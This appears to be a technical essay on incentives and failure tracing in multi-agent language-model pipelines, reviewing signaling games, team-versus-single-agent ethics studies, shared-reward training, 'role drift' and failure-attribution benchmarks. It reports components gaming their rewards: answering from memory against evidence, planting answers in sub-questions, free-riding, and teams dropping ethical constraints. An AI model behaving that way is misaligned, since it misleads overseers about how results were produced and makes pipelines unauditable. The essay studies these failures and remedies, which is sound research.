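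With these numbers, the retriever can still send a coarse report of whether m is below or above 0.3, and the answerer then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. When m is exactly 0.3, the retriever's payoff is highest at an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so both reports give it the same payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither component gains by changing its own strategy alone. Three categories are impossible at this bias, and when b is 0.25 or more, no equilibrium has informative messages. There is also always an equilibrium in which the retriever's messages carry no information and the answerer ignores them.

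The sender also loses from this. In the example, its average cost is about 0.041, but would be 0.010 if it could commit in advance to honest reports and the answerer believed them. Sarıtaş and colleagues accordingly find that the sender discloses everything when it announces its reporting rule first and can't go back on it.

Commitment does not always help. *Binary Signaling under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Game* (Sarıtaş, Gezici and Yüksel, 2018) analyses a sender that knows which of two hypotheses is true and signals it over a noisy channel to a receiver that must pick one. If the sender and receiver have the same costs and prior probabilities, the signal is informative except in degenerate cases, such as when the receiver has no reason to prefer being right. If the sender wants the receiver to be right with probability α and wrong otherwise, communication works only when α is above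 one half.

Differing priors do no harm when neither the sender nor the receiver commits first, and the signal stays informative. But a sender that commits first may prefer to send nothing useful. Suppose the sender assigns a claim a 90% probability before looking, while the receiver assigns it 60%. Without a message, the receiver will accept the claim, which the sender expects to be right 90% of the time. If the channel is noisy enough, the sender expects a message to mislead the receiver more often than it helps.

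These theorems assume that players respond optimally to each other, that their biases are known, and that the quantities involved are simple. Language models may not behave that way, but training a component on a local reward could still lead it to exaggerate. In these games, extra information never lowers the best achievable result when the players share goals, but it can harm some or all of them when their goals conflict.

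### Constraints that disappear when a team divides a task

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks that set a business goal against ethical guidelines. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender, where false articles tended to attract more views, or a policy for treating possible sepsis patients on a limited budget. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Language models graded the proposals for ethics against the published guidelines for Claude, the model family used in the main tests. The software scores came from running the code.

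The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude.

| Tasks | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis policy | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more consultancy requests than teams did, and refusals earned top marks for ethics. Excluding refusals reduced the Opus 4.1 gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, which is still 1.59 standard deviations. Human raters also scored teams lower than single agents, at 0.38 against 0.72. They rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one, but only one person rated each proposal. GPT-4.1 showed no comparable gap, partly because its single agents also scored low on ethics.

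Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how teams divide work. A manager splits the task, each agent works on a narrow part, and constraints missing from an agent's task description tend to be lost. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. The team's top 50 recommendations contained 88% misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Sorting suspect articles to the top would make sense in a tool for fact-checkers, so the second agent may have lost track of what the ranking was for.

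The explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would compare the same team with and without the constraint copied into every sub-task. Some of their other findings suggest a different cause. When agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them, so in those runs the information was received but had no effect. Results also varied little across 90 teams with different sizes, structures and connections, although better-connected teams should have done better if missing information were the main problem.

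Dividing the work also does not always produce the gap, which nearly vanished with Opus 4.5 on two of the three groups of tasks. The newer model may write better sub-task descriptions, or its agents may apply the guidelines without a reminder. Dropped constraints probably explain some of the bad results, but the study does not establish what share.

### What to send along with the result

The original goal is usually the easiest thing to add to a handoff, since it is often only a sentence or two. Experiments by Bu and colleagues showed how much it can help to give later stages the original problem.

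Restrictions can be stated just as briefly. Sun and colleagues propose a format with four fields, which state that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. They replayed 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, with and without these fields. Adding all four cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero and raised the share of cases in which the agent recognised the restriction from 6.2% to 99.2%. The instruction to stop mattered most. Without it, forbidden actions rose to 7.0% and recognition fell to 40.6%, while removing any other single field led to no forbidden actions.

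In that test, the experimenters filled in the fields from the correct record, whereas Liu's writers had to fill in their own notes. Asking those writers for evidence, or for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, changed little. A format helps a sender include information it has but would otherwise leave out, but it can't supply understanding the sender lacks. By the same reasoning, a confidence score is only as good as the sender's ability to estimate it.

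A note of each document's origin would prevent a different mistake, even without the full text. If the three documents in the invented example all copied one original, they would always agree, and an answerer that treated them as independent would be 92.7% confident when it should be 70%.

Passing on the full text lets the receiver check the sender's account. *Quadratic Signaling Games with Channel Combining Ratio* (Sarıtaş, Stavrou and colleagues, 2021) models a receiver that combines the sender's message with its own noisy view of the original. The lowest achievable error falls when either the message or that view becomes clearer. But if sending carries a penalty and the receiver's own view is good enough, the sender does best to send nothing. A pipeline that passes on both a summary and all its sources may likewise be using resources to send the same information twice.

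Extra text can also distract the answerer, as the previous section described, and conflicting evidence is especially risky because it supports a rival answer. Suppose that reading all three documents confuses the answerer in a fraction q of cases, so that it guesses at random. Its accuracy is then

0.784 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q

This beats one random document if q is below about 0.30. A bare count does even better if it causes no confusion, but the answerer can't check it. One compromise is to send the count and the origins, and let the answerer open the documents when they disagree. Another, which follows from Liu's experiment, is to have the component that writes the summary reread the full record each time and still send the next component a short note. The writer then has to do the reading, and its context grows with every round.

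A builder can also leave the handoff unchanged and make the receiver more careful. When Sun and colleagues told the receiving agent to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. However, 95.3% of the handoffs still weakened or omitted the restriction, so any other component that read them without the same instruction could make the same mistake.

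## What happens when every component is rewarded for the final answer?

One remedy for conflicting objectives is a shared reward, where each component receives the whole system's reward. This removes incentive externalities by definition. The builder also no longer has to define what counts as a good intermediate output. Whether a question needs a search, for instance, depends on whether the answering model can answer it correctly without one, so a label that is right for one model may be wrong for another. But a shared reward doesn't ensure that the components find the best combination of behaviors, or that each keeps doing the job the builder gave it.

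### Training a pipeline on one score

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents MMOA-RAG, a system with four components. A query rewriter turns the question into one or more sub-questions. A retriever searches Wikipedia with them and returns ten passages in total. A selector lists the numbers of the useful passages, and an answerer writes a reply from those. The retriever stays fixed. A single Llama model with 8 billion parameters performs the other three roles, with a different prompt for each.

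In the first of two training phases, the model learns the expected formats by imitating examples of each job. The selector's examples are crude because a passage counts as useful if it shares any word, apart from very common ones, with the question or the correct answer.

The second phase uses multi-agent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that makes successful outputs more likely but limits how far the model moves in one update. The pipeline answers a training question from start to finish, and the program compares the reply with the correct answer. It computes an F1 score from 0 to 1, which is high only if the reply contains most of the correct words and few others. Each component i then receives

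reward of component i = F1 of the final answer + P_i

P_i is a penalty for that component alone and is usually zero. The rewriter loses 0.5 for writing more than four sub-questions, the selector loses 1 for repeating a passage number or breaking the format, and the answerer loses 0.5 for an overlong reply. A further term penalizes large departures from the model's state at the end of the first phase.

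The penalties stabilise training, but they bring back a small conflict. If a fifth sub-question raised F1 from 0.4 to 0.8, the rewriter's reward would still fall from 0.4 to 0.3, so the rewriter would learn to stop at four.

The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on three benchmarks. The best rival is whichever of the other training methods scored highest with the same model and retriever.

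| Benchmark | After imitation | After joint training | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.69 | 48.29 | 46.49 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 42.97 | 46.40 | 44.51 |
| AmbigQA | 46.71 | 48.59 | 45.92 |

One HotpotQA question asks what the athletic conference of the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team was called from 1988 to 1996. Before joint training, the rewriter produced one sub-question, about the team's current conference. None of the ten passages contained the answer. The selector kept eight of them, and the answerer wrote "Yankee Conference". After joint training, the rewriter added a sub-question about the conference's name in those years. The selector kept only the passage with the answer, and the answerer correctly wrote "North Atlantic Conference".

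The researchers also left one component at a time out of the joint training, and each of these versions did worse than the full system. Leaving out the selector did the least harm, apparently because the answerer had learned to ignore useless passages the selector passed on. On AmbigQA, leaving out the answerer did the most harm.

These comparisons support training more of the pipeline on the final score, but they don't isolate the effect of sharing the reward. A version with one untrained component also receives less training overall, and no version used reinforcement learning to train all three components on local rewards.

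The advantage also depended on the retriever. When the researchers replaced it with either of two stronger ones, without retraining, MMOA-RAG's F1 lead over the best rival shrank to between 0.3 and 1.4 points. A rival scored slightly higher on exact matches on 2WikiMultihopQA. The components may have adapted to the original retriever's typical results, or a better retriever may leave fewer errors for the other components to correct.

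In earlier work, *SmartRAG* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to one language model in several roles, training it to decide whether to search, to write the query and to give the answer. The reward was the answer's F1 score, plus one point for an exact match, minus 0.2 for each search. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, average F1 on three benchmarks was 43.9, compared with 42.5 for a pipeline that used GPT-4 to rewrite queries and a separately trained model to answer.

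Penalizing searches in the reward changed when the model searched. On three further benchmarks, where searching made little difference to accuracy, SmartRAG never searched, whereas a separately trained classifier selected 84% of the questions in one of them for search. To test how much joint training had improved the answerer, Gao and colleagues used a smaller model, keeping the trained queries but putting back the answerer from before reinforcement learning. F1 fell by 2.1 points on one benchmark, 0.7 on another and 0.2 on the third.

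### Moral hazard in teams

Economists have long known that people who share the proceeds of joint work may not work hard enough. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) studied this free-rider problem when pay can depend only on what the team produces. Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmstrom's article.

Partner i chooses an effort a_i, which costs that partner v_i(a_i). Together the efforts produce output x, and partner i receives a share s_i(x). The shares add up to x. The total surplus, output minus everyone's effort costs, is highest when each partner's last unit of effort produces exactly as much as it costs:

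∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

But a partner who receives only a share stops working when

s_i′(x) × ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

The two conditions agree only if s_i′(x) = 1 for every partner i, so that each partner receives the full value of any extra output. Since the shares add up to x, their derivatives must add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1 when there is more than one partner. This argument assumes that shares change smoothly with output. Border gives a longer proof that covers other rules.

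Suppose two partners produce x = a_1 + a_2 and each one's effort costs a_i²/2. Surplus is highest when both choose an effort of 1, which yields an output of 2 and a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each receives half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each chooses 0.5 and the surplus falls to 0.75.

The partners can restore full effort if they let an outsider keep part of the output. The outsider might pay each of them 0.8 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If one partner works fully, the other then gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by doing the same, and the outsider keeps 0.4. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

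The theorem only partly applies to AI pipelines. A training program can give every component the full score, because a score does not have to be divided as money does. Each component then has s_i′ = 1. If both partners in the example received the whole output, each would choose an effort of 1 without an outsider or a bonus.

Shirking can return when a component is also penalized for its own work. Suppose a reasoner and an answerer both receive the final accuracy as their reward, but each loses 0.001 for every token it writes. If the reasoner spends 100 tokens on intermediate conclusions, the answerer needs no extra tokens and accuracy is 0.85. If the reasoner writes nothing, the answerer can spend 300 tokens doing the missing work and reach 0.80. The answerer gains by doing this if accuracy would otherwise be below 0.50.

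The reasoner receives 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 for working and 0.80 for leaving its output blank. It therefore leaves the work to the answerer, even though accuracy falls and the pipeline writes 200 more tokens. Penalizing both components for every token in the pipeline would reverse the choice, because a blank would earn the reasoner only 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The problem arises because a penalty on each component's own length does not penalize the reasoner for the tokens it shifts to the answerer.

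*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports apparent shirking in ReMA, a system that trains a meta-thinking agent to plan and a reasoning agent to carry out the plan. The reasoning agent often left intermediate steps blank and left the work to the meta-thinking agent, which led to wrong answers. After training, the reasoning agent's steps influenced the rest of the reasoning much less than the meta-thinking agent's did. Instructions against trivial replies only partly fixed this.

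The blanks led to wrong answers, so they don't fit Holmstrom's account, in which the person who shirks gains by it. A more likely cause is that the score doesn't show which component earned it. If the planner succeeds despite a blank from its partner, a shared reward reinforces the blank as well. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free-riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit. One response is to use difference rewards, which compare the score with and without a component's output.

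### A coordination trap

Components with identical rewards can still settle on a poor combination. Suppose a reasoner can write its conclusions in format A or format B, and the answerer can learn to read one of them well. The invented scores are:

| | Answerer expects A | Answerer expects B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner writes A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reasoner writes B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If both components use A, switching only one of them lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3. The pair is a component-wise maximum: no change to a single component can improve it, although changing both would raise the score to 0.8. A shared reward does not help, because a lone switch lowers the reward for both components to 0.3. Better credit assignment would not help either, since the lone switch does cause the drop in score.

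The bonus scheme in the partnership example has the same weakness. If one partner doesn't work, the other would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn a bonus of 0.8. It is therefore stable for both partners to work, but also for neither to work.

Training both components at the same time doesn't guarantee an escape, because each usually tries out new outputs independently. Let q be the probability that the answerer expects B. Writing in B gives the reasoner a higher expected reward only if

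0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q > 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q

which requires q to be above 0.375. By symmetry, the answerer needs the reasoner to write B at least that often. If both start by trying B 20% of the time, they use it together in only 4% of runs. On average, reinforcement learning then moves both of them further towards A.

Testing pairs of settings would find the better combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three components with ten options each have 1,000 combinations, while testing each option separately takes 30 trials. A builder who can't test every combination has to rely on a good starting point. Gao and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two versions of their model, and the version that started out better also ended up better. The weaker version could have been caught in a trap, or training could have stopped before it caught up.

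### Role drift

A shared reward can also raise accuracy by changing which component does the work. Cao and colleagues tested two pipelines for what they call role drift, in which a component departs from its assigned job during training while final accuracy holds or rises.

In the retrieval pipeline, a query writer searches Wikipedia through a fixed retriever, and an answerer uses the retrieved passages to answer yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. The query writer and answerer are both Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. The answerer is instructed to rely on the passages and to say so if they don't support an answer, but its main shortcut is to answer from memory.

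The decomposition pipeline handles questions from MuSiQue that need several linked facts. A reasoner with 7 billion parameters reads the question and the supporting passages, then writes two to four sub-questions. It should refer to earlier answers only by placeholders such as "#1". An answerer with 0.5 billion parameters answers the sub-questions in order. Cao and colleagues made the answerer much weaker than the reasoner to match systems in which a capable model plans for cheaper ones, and to increase the pressure to drift. When a sub-question is too hard for the answerer, the reasoner can raise the reward by writing the answer into the sub-question.

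Both pipelines used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes an output more likely if it scores better than other attempts at the same question. The only reward was for the final answer. Training went through the questions ten times, and each experiment ran three times with different random seeds. Only the retrieval pipeline began with a round of imitation training.

To see whether the answerer still used its evidence, the researchers swapped in passages that implied the opposite answer. In the example about Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo, a false passage placed Mount Diablo in Nevada, so an answerer that followed the evidence would change its reply from "yes" to "no". During training, the share of replies that followed the swapped evidence fell steadily from 0.86 to 0.54. An answerer that ignored the passages completely would score 0.506. (The averages in their results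 table, from late in training, put the final share at 0.589.)

The share of the reasoner's sub-questions that contained an answer it should have left to the answerer rose from 0.14 to 0.60. Most of the rise was sudden, as the share tripled in a single pass through the data after the fourth. One question asked which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The reasoner's next sub-question should have referred to "#1", but it named Pecos County, Texas, which the reasoner had found in the passages. Pecos County is an intermediate answer, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoner stated the final one.

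Work on other systems partly supports this. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined search models rewarded during training only for their final answers. On HotpotQA, two models scored 0.564 and 0.586 out of 1 for how faithful their reasoning was to the retrieved text. A third model with competitive accuracy was usually less faithful. The evaluation did not compare the models with their earlier versions, so it shows that good accuracy can accompany unfaithful reasoning, but not that the reward caused it.

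Every component's reward is the system reward, so role drift is not strictly an incentive externality. Instead, there is a mismatch between that reward and what the builder wants from the system. Cao and colleagues therefore treat role drift as a form of reward hacking, in which a system exploits gaps in its reward. They point out that a reliable check of the final answer can't detect it.

### Role Anchor

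Their remedy, Role Anchor, adds a penalty when training changes the effect of a component's role prompt. It compares the component's predictions under that prompt with its predictions under a neutral one, which for the answerer just asks for a concise answer. Let h be the text so far and v a possible next token. The effect of the role prompt on that token is

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

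A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely, and a negative value means that it makes it less likely. Since adding the same amount to every token's value would not change the component's preferences, the method subtracts the average over a set C of candidate tokens:

ū(h, v) = u(h, v) − average of u(h, v′) over all v′ in C

C contains the five tokens that the current model considers most likely. The method then compares these values with those of a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

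L_role = average over positions and candidates of (ū_trained − ū_frozen)²

Training maximises the expected final reward minus λ times the sum of L_role over the components. The number λ sets how much accuracy the builder will give up to preserve the roles.

A simplified example with two candidate tokens shows what the penalty allows. Suppose the frozen answerer gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.3 with the role prompt, and the reverse with the neutral one. The role prompt doubles the probability of "no" and halves that of "yes", so the values of ū are +0.69 and −0.69. If the trained answerer gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1 under both prompts, the role prompt no longer has any effect, so both values are zero and the penalty is 0.69², or about 0.48.

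Suppose training has raised "no" to 0.6 and lowered "yes" to 0.3 under the neutral prompt, and the role prompt moves them to about 0.83 and 0.10. The raw effects are +0.32 and −1.06, but subtracting their average again gives +0.69 and −0.69, so the penalty is zero. The predictions can change without penalty as long as the role prompt still shifts them in the same way.

The table compares the two kinds of training, using averages over the three runs.

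| Pipeline | Measure | Shared reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Retrieval | Follows swapped evidence | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Retrieval | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |
| Decomposition | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposition | Sub-questions containing an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Decomposition | Accuracy without passages | 0.050 | 0.080 |

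Preserving the roles lowered accuracy by 0.067 in the retrieval pipeline and by 0.253 in the decomposition pipeline. Both retrieval accuracies are below the 0.5 expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, presumably because the answerer often reported that the passages didn't support an answer. The anchored answerer did well when it received a clear passage, so the retriever probably missed the evidence for many questions.

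In the decomposition pipeline, the shared reward alone raised accuracy by 0.310 during training, compared with 0.057 under Role Anchor. Cao and colleagues calculate that 86% of the apparent gain disappeared (± 19 percentage points across runs), and conclude that most of the improvement came from the reasoner doing the answerer's job.

That conclusion is plausible, because answers appeared in the sub-questions as accuracy rose, but 86% may overstate how much of the gain came from drift. The penalty applies to any change in the role prompt's effect, so it may also block useful learning. In the decomposition pipeline, accuracy was lower at medium penalty strengths (λ) than at the highest, even though the reasoner put more answers in the sub-questions. If the lost accuracy measured only drift, a weaker penalty should not have reduced accuracy more.

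Cao and colleagues also compared the directions in which training moved the models' weights. In the decomposition pipeline, the updates' alignment with a "drift direction" was 0.50 without the penalty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and −0.06 with it. They take this as a sign that Role Anchor redirects learning rather than just suppressing it. But they defined the drift direction as the average of the unpenalised updates at the height of the drift, so some alignment was bound to appear in the unpenalised runs. Successive updates under the penalty also had almost nothing in common in this pipeline, as one would expect if little learning remained.

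A small penalty worked best in the retrieval pipeline. With λ at 0.02, the share of replies that followed swapped evidence rose from 0.75 to 0.90, and accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.41. This suggests that answers from memory were less accurate than answers based on the passages, at least in those runs. However, the comparison runs without a penalty had much lower accuracy than those in the main experiment (0.34 against 0.447). The best value of λ also remains uncertain because the test had only 176 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 0.04 on a single run.

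Role Anchor also depends on the role prompt working before reinforcement learning begins, because it preserves whatever effect the prompt has at that point. In the original models, the role prompt raised evidence-following from 0.580 to 0.659 and lowered the rate of planted answers from 0.210 to 0.130. Both effects are modest, and the first was measured on the answerer before imitation training, whereas the frozen copy was taken after it. The method also needs trainable weights and access to token probabilities, so it can't protect a component that a builder can use only through a company's interface.

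*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards the use of evidence directly. Its reward is the difference between the log-probability of a response with the supporting documents and its log-probability without them. An answer that the model would have given anyway earns little, which discourages answering from memory. This approach doesn't depend on a role prompt, but it covers only roles that consist of using evidence. It would not stop a reasoner from planting answers it had read in the passages.

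### Is drift harmful if accuracy rises?

If the documents never change and people use only the final reply, an answerer that relies on memory may be the better choice, and it was more accurate in the main experiment. Whether drift is a problem depends on what else the builder wants from the pipeline.

The clearest cost appears when the documents change. An answerer that has learned to trust its memory will keep giving the old answer after someone updates the collection, and the swapped-passage test imitates this situation. We can use its results for a rough estimate of when drift stops paying. If a fraction f of questions concerns facts that have changed, the two answerers are equally accurate when

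0.447 × (1 − f) + 0.589 × f = 0.380 × (1 − f) + 0.869 × f

which gives f = 0.19. The anchored answerer would be better if more than about a fifth of the questions concerned changed facts. The real threshold is probably higher, because the test hands the answerer the new passage, while a working retriever may fail to find it. For a company whose prices and policies change often, even a higher threshold may be realistic.

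The argument from delegation is weaker in this experiment. A capable reasoner is supposed to divide the work so that cheap models can do most of it, perhaps in parallel. If it works out the answers itself, the builder is paying to run cheap models that only copy them. Cao and colleagues add that the shortcut may not transfer to new downstream components, but they didn't test this, and almost any answerer should be able to copy a planted answer easily. The large loss of accuracy under Role Anchor could also mean that the work was badly divided in the first place, since the hardest part went to a model with one fourteenth of the reasoner's parameters.

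Drift makes the pipeline harder to audit. In the Pecos County example, an inspector would expect the first sub-question to establish the county and the next to build on it. But the reasoner had already written the county into the later sub-questions, so the answerer could get the first sub-question wrong without affecting the result. The record would then contain a false step followed by a correct answer, and would not show where the county's name came from.

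## How can one tell which component causes a failure?

A pipeline's final accuracy shows how often it fails but not where. If the answerer can supply a fact from its training, a failed search does not lower the score. Component scores can also mislead, since a retriever's recall can rise while the final answers get worse. Reading through a failed run may not reveal the cause either. Qi and colleagues point out that one early error, such as a misrouted message, can cause further failures over several rounds and make the original cause hard to find.

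A more reliable method is to change one component's output, leave everything else alone, and see whether the final answer changes.

### Recording, replacing and rerunning

Diagnosis starts with a record of what each component received and produced at every handoff. The inputs recorded should include the prompt, the earlier messages the component could see, and any tool results. An engineer who has only the outputs can't tell whether the answering component misread the right passage or never received it.

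The engineer then replaces one component's output with a known good one and reruns everything after it. Many question-answering benchmarks list the passages that support each answer, so the engineer can use these in place of the retriever's. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 (invented figures), better retrieval could add about 0.20 with this answerer, and the remaining failures need a change elsewhere. Cao and colleagues made the same kind of replacement, but with deliberately wrong passages, to detect role drift.

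*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a result from the coding benchmark ChainSWE. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from a correct code repository, and 36.5% when it started from the repository as their earlier work had left it.

When an engineer substitutes a new version of a component rather than a correct output, they should run the old and new versions in every combination. In either case, they should rerun the downstream stages several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) recommends measuring this noise by repeating runs that are meant to be identical.

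Reruns may agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-task states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each state several times. A fixed script chose every action, so no language model added randomness. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final outcome in this test, so they might not have affected an accuracy figure.

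Zhang proves that comparing two outputs from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of their difference in effect, provided that both branches then run under the same conditions. If the state is not restored, one cannot always tell from a text log whether a choice helped or did harm. To adapt Zhang's example, suppose a retriever picks index A or index B according to a server condition that the log omits. The two conditions are equally common, and every logged run succeeds. Two different situations would produce this same log. In the first, A always works and B works only in the condition where the retriever picks it, so choosing A over B raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. In the second, B always works and A works only in its own condition, so choosing A over B lowers the chance from 100% to 50%.

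### An upgrade that fails on its own

In this invented example, a team has a new retriever and a new answerer, and measures the accuracy of all four combinations.

| | Old answerer | New answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| New retriever | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Perhaps the new retriever returns longer passages, which only the new answerer handles well. The new retriever lowers accuracy by 0.03 with the old answerer, so a team that ran only this test would reject it. But it raises accuracy by 0.06 with the new answerer, so rejecting it would have left the system with the new answerer at 0.64 instead of 0.70.

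The interaction is the difference that one upgrade makes to the effect of the other:

interaction = (0.70 − 0.64) − (0.57 − 0.60) = 0.09

Calculating the interaction from the answerer's side also gives 0.09, since upgrading the answerer adds 0.04 with the old retriever and 0.13 with the new one. If the interaction were zero, the team could safely test each upgrade alone.

The team may also want to know how much of the total gain of 0.10 each upgrade contributed. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. Applied here, it installs the upgrades one at a time, notes how much each adds when its turn comes, and averages over every possible order. Let K be the number of upgrades and R(S) the accuracy with only the upgrades in the set S installed. The Shapley value of upgrade i is

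φ_i = sum over every S without i of [|S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [R(S plus i) − R(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the upgrades in S come before i. Two upgrades have only two orders, so

retriever = (−0.03 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.015

answerer = (0.04 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.085

The values add up to 0.10, and each upgrade receives half of the interaction. Shapley showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The values must add up to the total. Upgrades that always add the same amount must get equal values, and an upgrade that never changes the score must get zero. If the system has two scores, the values for their sum must equal the sum of the values for each score.

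Neither 0.015 nor 0.085 is a change that anyone would see after installing an upgrade. The team should decide what to install from the table, and use the Shapley values only to divide the credit. (Zhang lists training methods that turn such values into rewards.)

When there are too many combinations to test, a team can retest rejected upgrades whenever another component changes, which requires fewer tests. In the example, the team would install the answerer first, then retest the retriever and find that it now helps.

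Detecting small differences also takes many questions. If each cell of the table came from a different set of 500 questions, the drop of 0.03 would be about one standard error and the interaction of 0.09 about two. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces the error. Repeated runs average out the model's randomness, but not the variation due to which questions are in the test.

### Repairs to an image-captioning system

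Engineers ran into these problems before they built pipelines from language-model agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued from experience at Google that no input to a machine learning system is independent of the others. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if an upstream signal has long been too high, the model that uses it has probably learned to compensate for the error, and an unannounced correction will then make its predictions worse.

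Sculley and colleagues also described chains of models in which each model learns to correct the output of the one before. These chains can reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate harms the system. This resembles the coordination trap, where only a joint change helps. One of their remedies is to keep using a frozen copy of an upstream signal until engineers have checked the new version. They gave no measurements of how common or large these effects are.

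Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured how each component contributed to failures in an image captioning system. A visual detector lists words for the image's contents. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker picks the best match. For 1,000 images, crowd workers corrected the output of one component at a time. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected output, and workers rated the new captions.

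| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected repairing the detector to help more than repairing the reranker. The test favours the reranker because people choose the final caption when it is repaired, and people also rate the result. But this repair could not help with the 19.2% of images for which most workers found no good caption among the ten available.

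Some repairs made captions worse. In an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person, because the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability. Correcting only the detector's activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, although a change that small could be due to chance. Nushi and colleagues concluded that a better detector would need a better language model.

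On average, however, the interactions were modest. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. The main results cover only five of the eight possible combinations, so larger interactions between pairs of components could have cancelled out undetected.

### Benchmarks for tracing failures

Rerunning a pipeline is expensive, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the cause of a failure by reading the record of the run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. For each failure, three experts marked the agent and step responsible for the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels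 and settled these by discussion.

The best automated results were 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can point to the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a dataset of complete records of 220 failures from three systems. They then gave a language-model agent different amounts of information about each failure.

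| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record of inputs, outputs and settings | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Complete records made a large difference, but the method still missed the decisive step in about two thirds of cases. Reruns added little, perhaps because the method used them only for simple checks of single steps. Early mistakes were especially hard to trace in Magentic-One, one of the systems, where the method found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. These methods may therefore most often miss the harm that an upstream component does to later ones.

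The two datasets also assign blame differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. The Who&When rule assigns responsibility to the first agent, because correcting its error would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure becomes inevitable, which here is the failed check. A method that traces the events correctly could therefore be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

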